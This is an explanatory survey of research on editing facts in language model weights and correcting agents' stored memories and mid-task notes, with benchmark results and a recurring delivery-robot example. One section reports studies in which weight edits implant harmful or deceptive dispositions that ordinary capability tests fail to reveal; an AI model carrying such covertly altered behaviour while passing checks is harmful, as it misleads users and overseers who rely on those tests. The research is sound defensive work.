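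Testing an edit only with direct questions understates how much the choice of layer matters. He and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and asked it two-hop questions, which chain two facts. For example, answering "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" requires identifying the building and then its country. When they edited the first fact at layer 5, the model gave the new answer to a rephrased direct question 92.5% of the time and to the two-hop question 28.3% of the time. At layer 20, the rates were 31.7% and 3.3%. The researchers suspect that rephrasing a question changes its key more in later layers.

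For the second fact, edits in early layers did worse, with two-hop accuracy of 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20. This is probably because the model identifies the building partway through its layers, so an edit to the building's country in an earlier layer comes too soon to be used. Storing copies of the edit in six layers raised accuracy on these questions to 39.8%. But on a separate test, the share of neighboring facts that survived the edit fell from 76.3% with one layer to 17.0% with six.

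The alternative, in-context editing, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt. Every layer can then draw on the sentence "the east door is locked" while the model writes, so the depth at which the model needs the fact should matter less. However, the edit lasts only while that sentence remains in the context.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether consequences follow from an edit. RippleEdits uses six criteria, which are easiest to see with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of them test intended consequences:

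- Logical generalization: Nicholas should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should take Nicholas's profession into account.
- Compositionality II: a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should do so too, because Prince founded it.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".

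Two test for leakage:

- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The benchmark has 2,000 edits for recent facts, 1,000 for random facts and 1,000 for popular ones, although the abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test queries. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models ranging from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test queries that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%.

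In-context editing, in which the prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact, did best. On random facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 82.5% with this prompt and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers could not edit, reached 90.3% with the prompt. Subject aliasing, which was nearly always easy, inflated every method's average. On logical generalization for popular facts, GPT-3 scored only 31.0% even with the new fact in its prompt, partly because it often declined to answer.

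Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of failures, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. If this carries over to agents, a robot that fails may more often have no usable answer about where the door leads than still head for the east door.

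In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains, using questions that link two, three or four facts and editing one or more of those facts. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately. Before editing, the model answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it answered 7.4% correctly, although in 84.6% of cases it could recall every fact in the new chain when asked about each one separately. Failure to store the edits therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

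Asking the model to write out its reasoning helped, and it shows how accuracy changes with the length of the chain:

| GPT-J, reasoning written out | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| ROME | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| MEMIT | 23.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| MEND | 11.3% | 13.4% | 9.6% |

The model edited with ROME did almost as well as the unedited model on two-fact questions but far worse on four-fact questions, even though the unedited model was most accurate on those. Part of this decline comes from the number of edits, since longer chains usually contain more changed facts. Accuracy with ROME was 23.7% on questions with one edit and 5.0% on those with four. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from longer chains and how much from more edits.

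Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which keeps the edits as text outside the model and checks each intermediate answer against those edits. With GPT-J, MeLLo reached 38.9%, about twice ROME's 19.9% over chains of all lengths.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The gap between weight edits and methods that supply the fact as text has since widened. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on Llama-3.1-8B. On MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, the weight editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored 7.1% and 7.4%, and EchoEdit scored 68.6%. On popular facts from RippleEdits, the three scored 8.0%, 8.2% and 53.1%. EchoEdit builds a small graph of the facts around an edit, updates it with rules, and uses it to answer questions one step at a time. Without the graph, its MQuAKE score fell to 32.8%.

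Weight edits looked better on MQuAKE's real-world updates, where MEMIT scored 45.3%. But those updates date from 2021 to 2023, and Llama 3.1 is newer, so it probably already had many of the new facts. Zhong and colleagues left a 2023 model out of this test for that reason.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a score of 95.48% on MQuAKE with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Reason-KE++*. In the same comparison, ROME scored 12.00%, 8.83% and 5.46% on chains of two, three and four facts. Their method trains a model to restate the new facts, break the question into parts and answer each part in turn. The prompt contains the facts the model needs, sometimes along with irrelevant ones. When four irrelevant facts were added, several older methods lost a lot of accuracy, and this method fell from 98.8% to 88.0% on four-fact chains.

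The 95.48% score measures reasoning from supplied facts after training on other MQuAKE questions, so it is weak evidence about whether an edit to the weights would spread. Wu and colleagues also found that rewarding only correct final answers raised final accuracy, while their measure of the intermediate steps fell to 19%. *PokeMQA* (2023) had introduced a stricter score for this problem, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is right. Wrong intermediate steps matter more in a plan than in a quiz, even when the final answer is correct, because the robot carries them out.

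*ChainEdit* edits a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. It mines logical rules, such as "the first lady is the president's spouse", from a database and keeps those the language model also accepts. When a fact changes, the method applies the rules, asks the model for any missing names and writes the derived facts into the weights together with the original edit. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, logical generalization rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, although success on the edit itself fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. A variant of MEMIT avoided most of that loss.

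Rules don't always determine what should follow from an edit. If Alice becomes Carol's sibling, either one could take on the other's father, and *ChainEdit* has to store both possibilities. The paper also criticizes RippleEdits for relying on outside facts that a model may not have learned. A model that places a university in the wrong city can reason correctly from an edit and still fail the test. Applying *ChainEdit*'s approach to a delivery robot would mean working out every route that a locked door affects and editing those as well, so the editor would do most of the planning.

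The problem persists in larger models. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEdit to 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using facts arranged from broad concepts down to specific instances. Edits often spread too far, especially edits to broad concepts. The edits improved accuracy within the edited subject but made models less stable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions.

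### Why some consequences follow and others do not

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose an explanation based on gradients. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, they define

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

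Each gradient shows how changes to the weights would make an answer more or less likely. A small step that raises the probability of one answer also raises the other's if the two gradients point the same way, but has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles. The measure uses the answers from before the edit, so it is a proxy for how closely the model stores the two facts together.

In edits made with ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, gradient similarity correlated at up to 0.85 with how well the consequences of an edit followed. The researchers found no such correlation for facts that should stay the same, and they don't claim that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

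Three kinds of failure make the idea more convincing, because logic alone wouldn't predict them. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the model also answers "Syria". The original and negated statements have very similar gradients.
- Asked which language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" again. The edited answer has a higher similarity to the original fact than the correct answer, "Arabic", does. Qin and colleagues call this an over-ripple error.
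- Asked about the edited fact in another language, the model often misses the change. Here similarity is close to zero.

Their summary links failures to low similarity, which fits the last case but not negation, where the edit spreads easily and shouldn't. Similarity seems to predict whether an edit will affect another statement, but not whether it should. The share $s(k)$ in ROME's formula also depends on how the model represents two inputs, not on how they are logically related. An edit about the east door may therefore be closer to "The west door is locked" than to "take the lift", even when only "take the lift" follows from the edit.

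### Letting the edited model write freely

Most published scores for edit success come from a test that gives the model part of the correct answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this test, called teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks the model's prediction for the next one. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have started with another first name, the test still supplies "Horacio" and gives credit if the model then predicts "Coppola".

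Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the success rate of edits depends on the test. They built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing collections and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Success was about 96% under the usual test, but when the models wrote freely, the average over six methods on Llama-2-7B was 38.5%. That average includes one method that scored 1.2%; ROME scored 58.5%.

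To find the cause, they changed one part of the test at a time. The rows below add up, so each includes the changes above it (Llama-3-8B, 3,000 questions; FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory module):

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
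| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

Supplying the correct tokens hides many failures, but cutting the answer off at the target's length hides more in most columns. Edited models often gave the correct answer and then repeated it or added something false. Teacher forcing also hides these errors, because the test ends where the target does. RippleEdits has a milder version of this weakness because it lets the model write up to 20 tokens and accepts any text that contains the target.

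An agent reads its own text when it decides what to do next, so if it rambles after a right answer, a false sentence in the rambling can end up in its plan. In a chatbot, the same rambling is sometimes only a formatting problem.

The gap has the same cause as the problem with the corridor patch, which passed every single-step test. Teacher forcing tests how the edited model continues correct text it didn't write, while free generation tests how it continues its own text. Free generation is thus a small closed-loop test in which only the text changes. It also revealed damage from repeated editing, with average success of about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

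### Editing a disposition

The same methods can change how a model tends to behave. The edit then pairs a situation with an action, rather than a subject with an object as in a factual edit. For example, a model asked "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" might answer "I give credit to my teammates" before an edit and "I exaggerate my contributions" after it.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, built BehaviorBench to study such edits. It has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers: noticing the moral side of an everyday situation, judging fairly clear cases, and choosing in real dilemmas, such as a request to end a dying patient's life. Some edits change which action the model chooses, and others change how it judges an action. The researchers tested ROME, fine-tuning and in-context editing on nine open-weight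 models, and in-context editing on 20 proprietary ones.

Edits to the weights usually produced the wanted behavior in the edited scenario, whether that behavior was good or harmful. A single edit could also substantially raise or lower moral accuracy, the share of morally correct answers, across many other scenarios. Edits to the weights generally shifted this score more than prompts did. The shifts were largest for judgments about justice and virtue and smallest for those about duties. The paper gives the sizes of these shifts only in bar charts.

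This is evidence that a very narrow change can alter conduct broadly, but an over-ripple error may explain part of the shift. An edit that teaches the model to call one bad action acceptable could make it call every action acceptable. Because the datasets contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, giving the same answer every time would pull accuracy toward 50%. This wouldn't explain improvements after benevolent edits. The scenarios also test what the model says it would do or how it judges an action, which may differ from what it does over a long task.

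Harmful edits are a security risk because ordinary tests of ability may not reveal them. After harmful edits with ROME, Llama-3-8B's score fell only from 62.2% to 61.8% on a test of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.2% to 84.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its reported score on school arithmetic was 99.6% both before and after editing, which looks too high for a model of this size, so that test may not be informative. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a public model could run these tests and find nothing wrong. Checking where the weights came from and testing behavior as well as ability seem like the minimum precautions.

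Outsiders cannot access the weights of proprietary models, so they can edit these models only through the prompt. In the study, benevolent in-context edits worked much better than harmful ones. Newer models, such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, resisted harmful edits better than their predecessors.

### From multi-hop questions to plans

A multi-hop question resembles a plan in that each step uses the result of the one before, so one outdated fact can make every later step wrong. An edited model that can't work out which floor a locked door cuts off will probably also struggle to plan around that door. But planning also requires the model to identify which facts are relevant. The question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" names both links in the chain. A planner told to "Deliver this parcel to the third floor" first has to find out that the east door matters,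 since the instruction doesn't mention it, and then compare routes that use the door with routes that don't.

Answering the question also involves no actions, so a wrong intermediate answer changes the text that follows but nothing in the building. A robot that takes the wrong corridor has to continue from there, perhaps with less battery and a late parcel. The four links in a four-fact question are fixed in advance, whereas the states on a delivery round depend on the agent's own earlier choices.

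Feedback could make planning easier or harder than one would expect from MQuAKE's questions. A robot that finds the east door locked gets a second chance to use the edited fact, which no model gets in MQuAKE. It might then take the west stairwell and finish only a few minutes late. Or it might write "east door jammed, try again" in its notes and come back every ten minutes, even though it answers every question about the door correctly.

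## Correcting an entry in an agent's stored memory

Suppose a delivery robot saves "east door jammed, try again" to its long-term memory. The next week, it retrieves the entry while delivering a parcel to the third floor, so it goes to the east door, waits there for ten minutes and saves a record of the round. It may retrieve that record on later deliveries too. An engineer can replace the original entry in seconds because it is ordinary text, but by then the robot may have several other entries based on it, and the correction doesn't change any of them.

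### Why agents repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that store each task with the solution they produced and retrieve similar tasks as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans paths for a car, and one classifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new solution resembled the old one, which the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the old solution was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then store it again.

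The health-records agent started with 100 correct examples. With that memory frozen, it answered 16.9% of questions correctly. When it stored every task it finished, it accumulated 2,411 records, but its accuracy was only 13.0%. When it stored only solutions that matched the known answer, accuracy rose to 38.9%. For the driving agent, the researchers also ran a version that retrieved the same examples with correct solutions substituted. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind this version, which suggests that errors in its records caused later errors.

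Deleting records that had led to poor results raised the health-records agent's accuracy to 42.7%, but this required a reliable judge of results. When a language model judged the results, the same deletion rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### What a correction leaves behind

Agents also store conclusions, which can outlast the facts behind them. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a supply-chain assistant 24 facts per episode, 6 of them wrong. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions about the facts and saved its answers. The researchers corrected each wrong fact twenty steps after it arrived. With an outdated conclusion still in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when the researchers removed it. When they replaced it with an unrelated sentence of the same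 length, accuracy was 99.1%, so the extra text did not cause the drop. If errors were independent, an agent that needed ten such answers in a row would get all of them right 38% of the time with the outdated conclusions and 96% of the time without them.

Some conclusions drawn from a corrected fact remain true. Suppose the agent believed that both stairwell doors were open and noted that "the third floor is reachable by stairs". If the entry is corrected to say that the east door is locked, the note is still true because the other door is open. In the supply-chain test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

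To find that quarter, Chae and colleagues use what they call a certificate: a set of sources whose values are enough to force the conclusion, whatever the values of the others. "The east door is open" is a certificate for the note about the third floor. If the agent records a link from that fact to the note, a correction works like this:

1. The east door turns out to be locked, so the agent follows the link and withdraws the note.
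2. It works the note out again from all the current facts, finds the west door open and restores the note.
3. It records a new link, this time from the west door, so that a later change there will also bring up the note.

This procedure provably keeps stored conclusions consistent with the current facts, even when several facts change at once. The proof assumes that the agent computes each conclusion correctly, that the rules connecting facts to conclusions stay fixed, and that step 2 uses every relevant source, including those without a recorded link. A simpler scheme, which links a conclusion only to facts that would change it on their own, fails when both doors start open. Locking either door alone would not change the conclusion, so the agent records no link and keeps the note even after both doors are locked.

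A language model chose the links by picking out the memories that materially supported each conclusion. On the longest chains of reasoning, these links reached only about half of all descendants, but across all lengths they reached 95–100% of the outdated ones. Random links with the same precision and recall reached about two-thirds. The chosen links save no work when every link in a chain is essential, as when a parcel leads to a recipient, then to an office, then to a floor. A planned route is probably closer to this case, since one impassable door can make the whole route unusable.

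Correcting an entry fully requires a record of which memories were derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists places where a deleted fact can survive, including raw logs, summaries, cached prompts and stored skills. It also notes that a summary that drops details usually loses the links to its sources. Searching for similar text is a poor substitute for those links, because a memory can closely resemble an outdated one and still be valid (*PACMI*, 2026). If "the east door is open" is outdated, a search for similar text could flag "the west door is open", which may still be true. It could also miss "allow six extra minutes for the third floor", even if that estimate was based on the outdated entry.

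### Two routes from one error

A wrong reply can affect later replies by getting into memory or by changing what the user asks next. If the robot wrongly tells a receptionist that the east door is open, she may ask it to take a parcel that way. The conversation then continues from a false premise even if the robot's memory contains no error.

An experiment from August 2026, in *When Errors Become Memories*, separates the two routes. The researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns each and introduced one error at turn 3. They wrote two versions of that turn's reply, as similar as possible except for one claim. One copy of the reply went to the component that updates memory and another to a language model playing the user, so they could make either copy wrong independently:

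| Run | Reply used to update memory | Reply the simulated user responds to |
|---|---|---|
| $cc$ | correct | correct |
| $ec$ | wrong | correct |
| $ce$ | correct | wrong |
| $ee$ | wrong | wrong |

After that turn, each run continued on its own. At each distance of $k$ turns from the error, the researchers took four measurements:

- Memory: whether the stored memory contains the error.
- Ordinary replies: whether the agent's reply states the error or relies on it.
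- Direct probes: whether the error appears when someone asks about the fact itself.
- Preference: how much more likely the model finds the wrong answer than the right one.

The last measure can register an error that never appears in any text. For a probe question $q_k$ and memory $M(k)$, it is

$$Y_P(k) = \frac{\log_2 P(a_{\mathrm{err}} \mid q_k, M(k))}{|a_{\mathrm{err}}|} - \frac{\log_2 P(a_{\mathrm{cor}} \mid q_k, M(k))}{|a_{\mathrm{cor}}|},$$

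where $a_{\mathrm{err}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{cor}}$ are the wrong and right answers and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. For any of the four measures $Y$, the effect of the memory route is the average of $Y_{ec} - Y_{cc}$, the effect of the question route is the average of $Y_{ce} - Y_{cc}$, and the total effect is the average of $Y_{ee} - Y_{cc}$.

One turn after the error, the total effect on ordinary replies was 0.584 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.642 for OLMo3-7B, meaning the error appeared about 60 percentage points more often than in the clean run. After twelve turns, the effect had fallen to 0.040 and 0.067. The effects on memory and direct probes faded more slowly, with those on direct probes starting at 0.944 and 0.767. Every memory contained the error at first, but only because the analysis was limited to conversations in which it was successfully written (125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 of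 144 for OLMo).

An error can therefore disappear from an agent's ordinary answers while it remains in memory, sometimes only because the conversation has moved to another subject. Someone who watched only those answers would probably conclude that the error was gone, until a question about the east door brought it back.

The memory route had the larger effect on memory, direct probes and preference. The question route was generally weaker and depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject. The combined effect of the two routes was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects, probably because either route is often enough to produce the error. The memory route was somewhat less dominant for errors about plans. With OLMo, these errors lasted longest of the six kinds tested, and both routes sustained them. With Qwen, errors about preferences lasted longest, and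 the question route contributed more to errors about plans and routines.

The error's persistence also depended on how the agent stored its memory. The error gradually faded when the agent rewrote a single running memory after every turn, but it remained when each turn was stored as a separate entry. This makes correction a tradeoff, because rewriting dilutes an error but also tends to erase the links needed to trace it.

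The researchers then tried three repairs on Qwen with the running memory, each applied just before the third turn after the error. They measured what remained with direct probes:

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation and previous reply | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The first two reductions add up to almost exactly the third, so the effects of the two repairs seem to overlap little. The 98.3% is probably a best case for real agents, because the researchers had an error-free state to restore, while an engineer usually has to reconstruct one from a memory that the mistake has already affected.

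### When other records still hold the right answer

The damage a wrong entry does depends heavily on the rest of the memory. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an assistant's records of long conversations with text and images. They chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly, edited the relevant records, ran the rest of the conversation and asked the questions again. Since any edit can change what a model does later, they compared each error with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences.

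Replacing a fact with a plausible wrong value led to wrong answers 45% of the time, compared with 2% for the harmless edit. The increase was 68 percentage points when no other record supported the right answer and 10 points when other records or images did. Leaving a fact out raised the rate of wrong answers by 59 points without that support and by 5 points with it.

Correcting one entry may also change little if other entries repeat the error, as when five old delivery records describe the east door as usable. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, because they planted one error at a time, but they list consistent errors across several records as the hardest kind to diagnose.

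An agent can't reliably find such errors by itself. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a planted wrong value, the assistant cited the altered record as evidence. When it checked its own work without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of these cases. Checking every answer can also introduce errors. On a full benchmark, a smaller model's self-repair fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers and broke 44 of 1,244 right ones.

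### Faulty rules that come back

Many agents turn their experience into general rules, such as "for the third floor, try the east door first". *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how such a rule could return after someone deletes it, a process it calls error reproduction. The agent acts on the rule, stores a record of those actions, and later writes a new rule from the record. Deleting the old rule doesn't change the record or any rules already derived from it.

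The direct evidence for this is correlational. The researchers flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents would retrieve certain rules, fail at the tasks, and write new rules from those failures. The paper also doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

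Its remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past tasks and their outcomes but stores no rules. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterward. The researchers compared four kinds of memory with three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all in text-based environments where the agent has to act. These are the average success rates on held-out tasks:

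| What the agent keeps | Success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance in both conditions but stored it in only one. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, from 54.7% to 26.7% in the worst case and from 96.0% to 92.7% in the mildest. This is good evidence against keeping unchecked rules, but weaker evidence for reproduction, since bad rules could do this much harm just by being retrieved repeatedly. Checking rules before storing them raised the success of a rules-only agent from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks, but adding the checked rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

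Even when rules are discarded, the engineer also has to mark or remove the records that led to them. An agent that keeps ten records of rounds through the east door, for example, can use them to write the same bad guidance tomorrow.

### The same fact in a note and in the weights

An engineer might put a correction in both the memory and the weights, so that each backs up the other, since models sometimes ignore a correct note in the prompt. Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *TASK Memory* that when a model had the outdated fact in its weights, it gave that fact despite the note on 4.9% to 46.3% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

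Using both places helped consequences follow. On multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% with notes alone, 5.5% with weight edits alone and 76.8% with both. But it usually made leakage worse. The researchers asked about other subjects to which the new fact didn't apply, much like asking about the west door after a correction to the east door. They counted how often the model gave the corrected fact as its answer anyway:

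| Model | Note only | Note and weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Phi-4 | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14.3% | 10.7% |

These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly without the note. Across all neighboring questions, Qwen3-8B's rates were 39.2% and 52.7%, compared with 2.8% for the weight edit alone. The note therefore seems to cause most of the leakage, and the edit increases it in four of the five models.

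In this test, the prompt included the note for every question, even unrelated ones. A good retrieval system would leave it out more often. Zhao and colleagues show the agent a note only if some part of the question has a large enough share $s(k)$, the term in ROME's formula that measures how strongly an edit about one subject affects another input. With 300 notes in memory, ordinary keyword retrieval preserved 64.9% of the correct answers about other subjects, and this check raised the figure to 96.9%.

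When outdated notes stayed in memory alongside the corrected ones, Qwen3-8B gave the outdated value in 53% of its answers about revised facts. An engineer who replaces a note should therefore also retire the old note and any weight edit that encodes the same fact. It is still unclear whether this improves performance on long tasks. Zhao and colleagues tried their full method on tasks that involved operating apps, but the 8-billion-parameter agent completed almost none of them with or without memory.

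### A procedure for correcting a memory

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a nearly complete repair procedure on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. The procedure traces recorded links from the faulty memory to later claims, plans, tool calls and memories. It keeps whatever has independent support, deactivates unsupported memories and reruns only the steps that matter for the failed answer. It corrected the answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But the language model redid more of the work, and the failure came back later in 12.1% of its cases, compared with 26.6% for the procedure, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the memory is fixed.

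For the entry about the east door, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Find the descendants before changing anything. Follow recorded links to conclusions, summaries, rules and records of past rounds. If summarizing has destroyed the links, check every entry that could affect a route to the third floor.
2. Withdraw the descendants, then work them out again from the corrected facts, starting with those closest to the source. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) likewise makes a repaired memory available only once the memories it depends on are ready. One independent source is not always enough to keep a descendant: Wang and colleagues' check would keep a plan with a destination and a budget even if the source supported only the destination.
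3. Repair the other route. Correct the recent conversation, tell users who received the wrong information, and look for queued tasks and unfinished plans that assume the old fact. (Notes within a running task need the same treatment.) Some actions can't be undone, such as a parcel already left at the wrong door.
4. Retire old versions of the fact, including any earlier edit to the weights.
5. Ask about the fact directly. *HEAMS* (2026) has strict rules for such probes. After a deletion, the agent fails if it reveals the old value at all, even while explaining that someone deleted it. After a change that affects another value, it has to give the new value alone and as a current fact, so "will change to" counts as a failure.
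6. Run ordinary deliveries too, including some that should use the west door, and repeat both kinds of test after the agent has written new memories. A robot that correctly describes the east door may still retrieve an old route through it, and a robot that delivers today's parcels without trouble may not have needed the third floor.

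## Changing a note or plan mid-task and letting the agent replan

The delivery robot is halfway to the east stairwell when the engineer learns that the door is locked. The engineer can correct the robot's long-term memory after the round, but for now has to change the notes, plan and written reasoning that the agent is working from. The engineer adds a message or rewrites a line, then lets the agent continue.

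The agent may then follow the change for the rest of the round and use the west stairwell in both directions. It may turn west briefly and then return to the old route, or it may ignore the change altogether. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the agent works out its next action afresh and on how much of the old plan is still in its prompt.

### A file system with changing locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small task in which the facts keep changing. An agent manages three log files and a report, each of which is locked or unlocked and sits in one of two folders. It has eight commands, one per turn, to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and it must leave the report locked. The first message gives the lock status of every file. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random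 file and names the file, but not its new status. The agent has to work that out from the history, which stays in the prompt in full.

The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason before each command or write the command directly, using the same weights. A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file, and the violation rate is the share of such attempts among all attempts to move or delete a file that was still in its original folder:

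| What the agent does | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Writes commands directly | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasons each turn, keeps only past commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasons each turn, also keeps its short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasons each turn, keeps notes and all past reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Almost all of the benefit came from reasoning at the current turn. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents didn't avoid violations by doing less. Reasoning from earlier turns mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven switches, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when it reasoned but kept only its past commands, and 1.7% when it kept everything.

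### When a note becomes wrong

To test a mid-task change, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 150 points per model at which the agent had correctly noted whether a log file was locked. They continued the task from each point twice, once with no news about the file and once with an announcement that its lock status had changed, which made the note wrong. Update sensitivity is the difference in how often the agent moved the file between the two runs. It is positive when the announcement led the agent to move a newly locked file less often or a newly unlocked file more often. A score of 1 would mean that the agent always adjusted, and 0 means no net response.

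With the old note in the prompt and no fresh reasoning, update sensitivity was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B. With fresh reasoning, it was 0.33 and 0.31. The effect is easiest to see in the 75 cases per model in which the note recorded an unlocked file and the switch then locked it:

| Times the agent moved the file (of 75) | No news | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
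| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 | 1 |

Qwen3-8B without reasoning did worse with the outdated note than with no note. It moved the newly locked file only 10 times when the researchers removed the notes.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 21 unsafe moves. In all 21 cases, the same file had been toggled before, and in eleven the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. In a rerun, labeling each announcement with the command it followed reduced these errors from 26 to 13. An engineer who sends two messages about the same file should therefore probably timestamp each one.

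Correct information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct action. In a test on 400 saved prompts, researchers gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock immediately before it wrote a command. Without reasoning, its violation rate fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it wrote its own reasoning. With the table, the model answered questions about the locks perfectly, but it checked files less and moved them more, and its total violations rose from 21 to 32 despite the lower rate.

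### Replacing the reasoning or editing one value in it

Two further experiments compare a large edit to the agent's reasoning with a small one. Both used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and the model wrote its reasoning separately for each version. Neither model ever moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning.

In one experiment, the researchers put the reasoning written for the unlocked version into the locked history. In the other, they left the model's reasoning in place and changed only the statements of that file's lock, from "locked" to "unlocked":

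| Reasoning supplied in the locked history | Qwen3-8B moves the file | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| Written for the unlocked version | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| The model's own, with the lock statements changed | 0 of 107 | 0 of 78 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents moved the locked file 45 times, about as often as they moved the file when it really was unlocked (41 times). Switching the history while holding the reasoning fixed had almost no effect, changing the decision in at most two pairs.

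The small edit did register when the researchers asked about the lock. They measured the model's readout,

$$s = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked}),$$

for the next word after "the file is currently". For Qwen3-8B, the edit lowered the average from 8.3, or odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favor of "locked", to 2.5, or about 12 to 1. The log-probability of the move command also shifted by about a quarter as much as with a full swap. But across both versions of the histories, the edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair.

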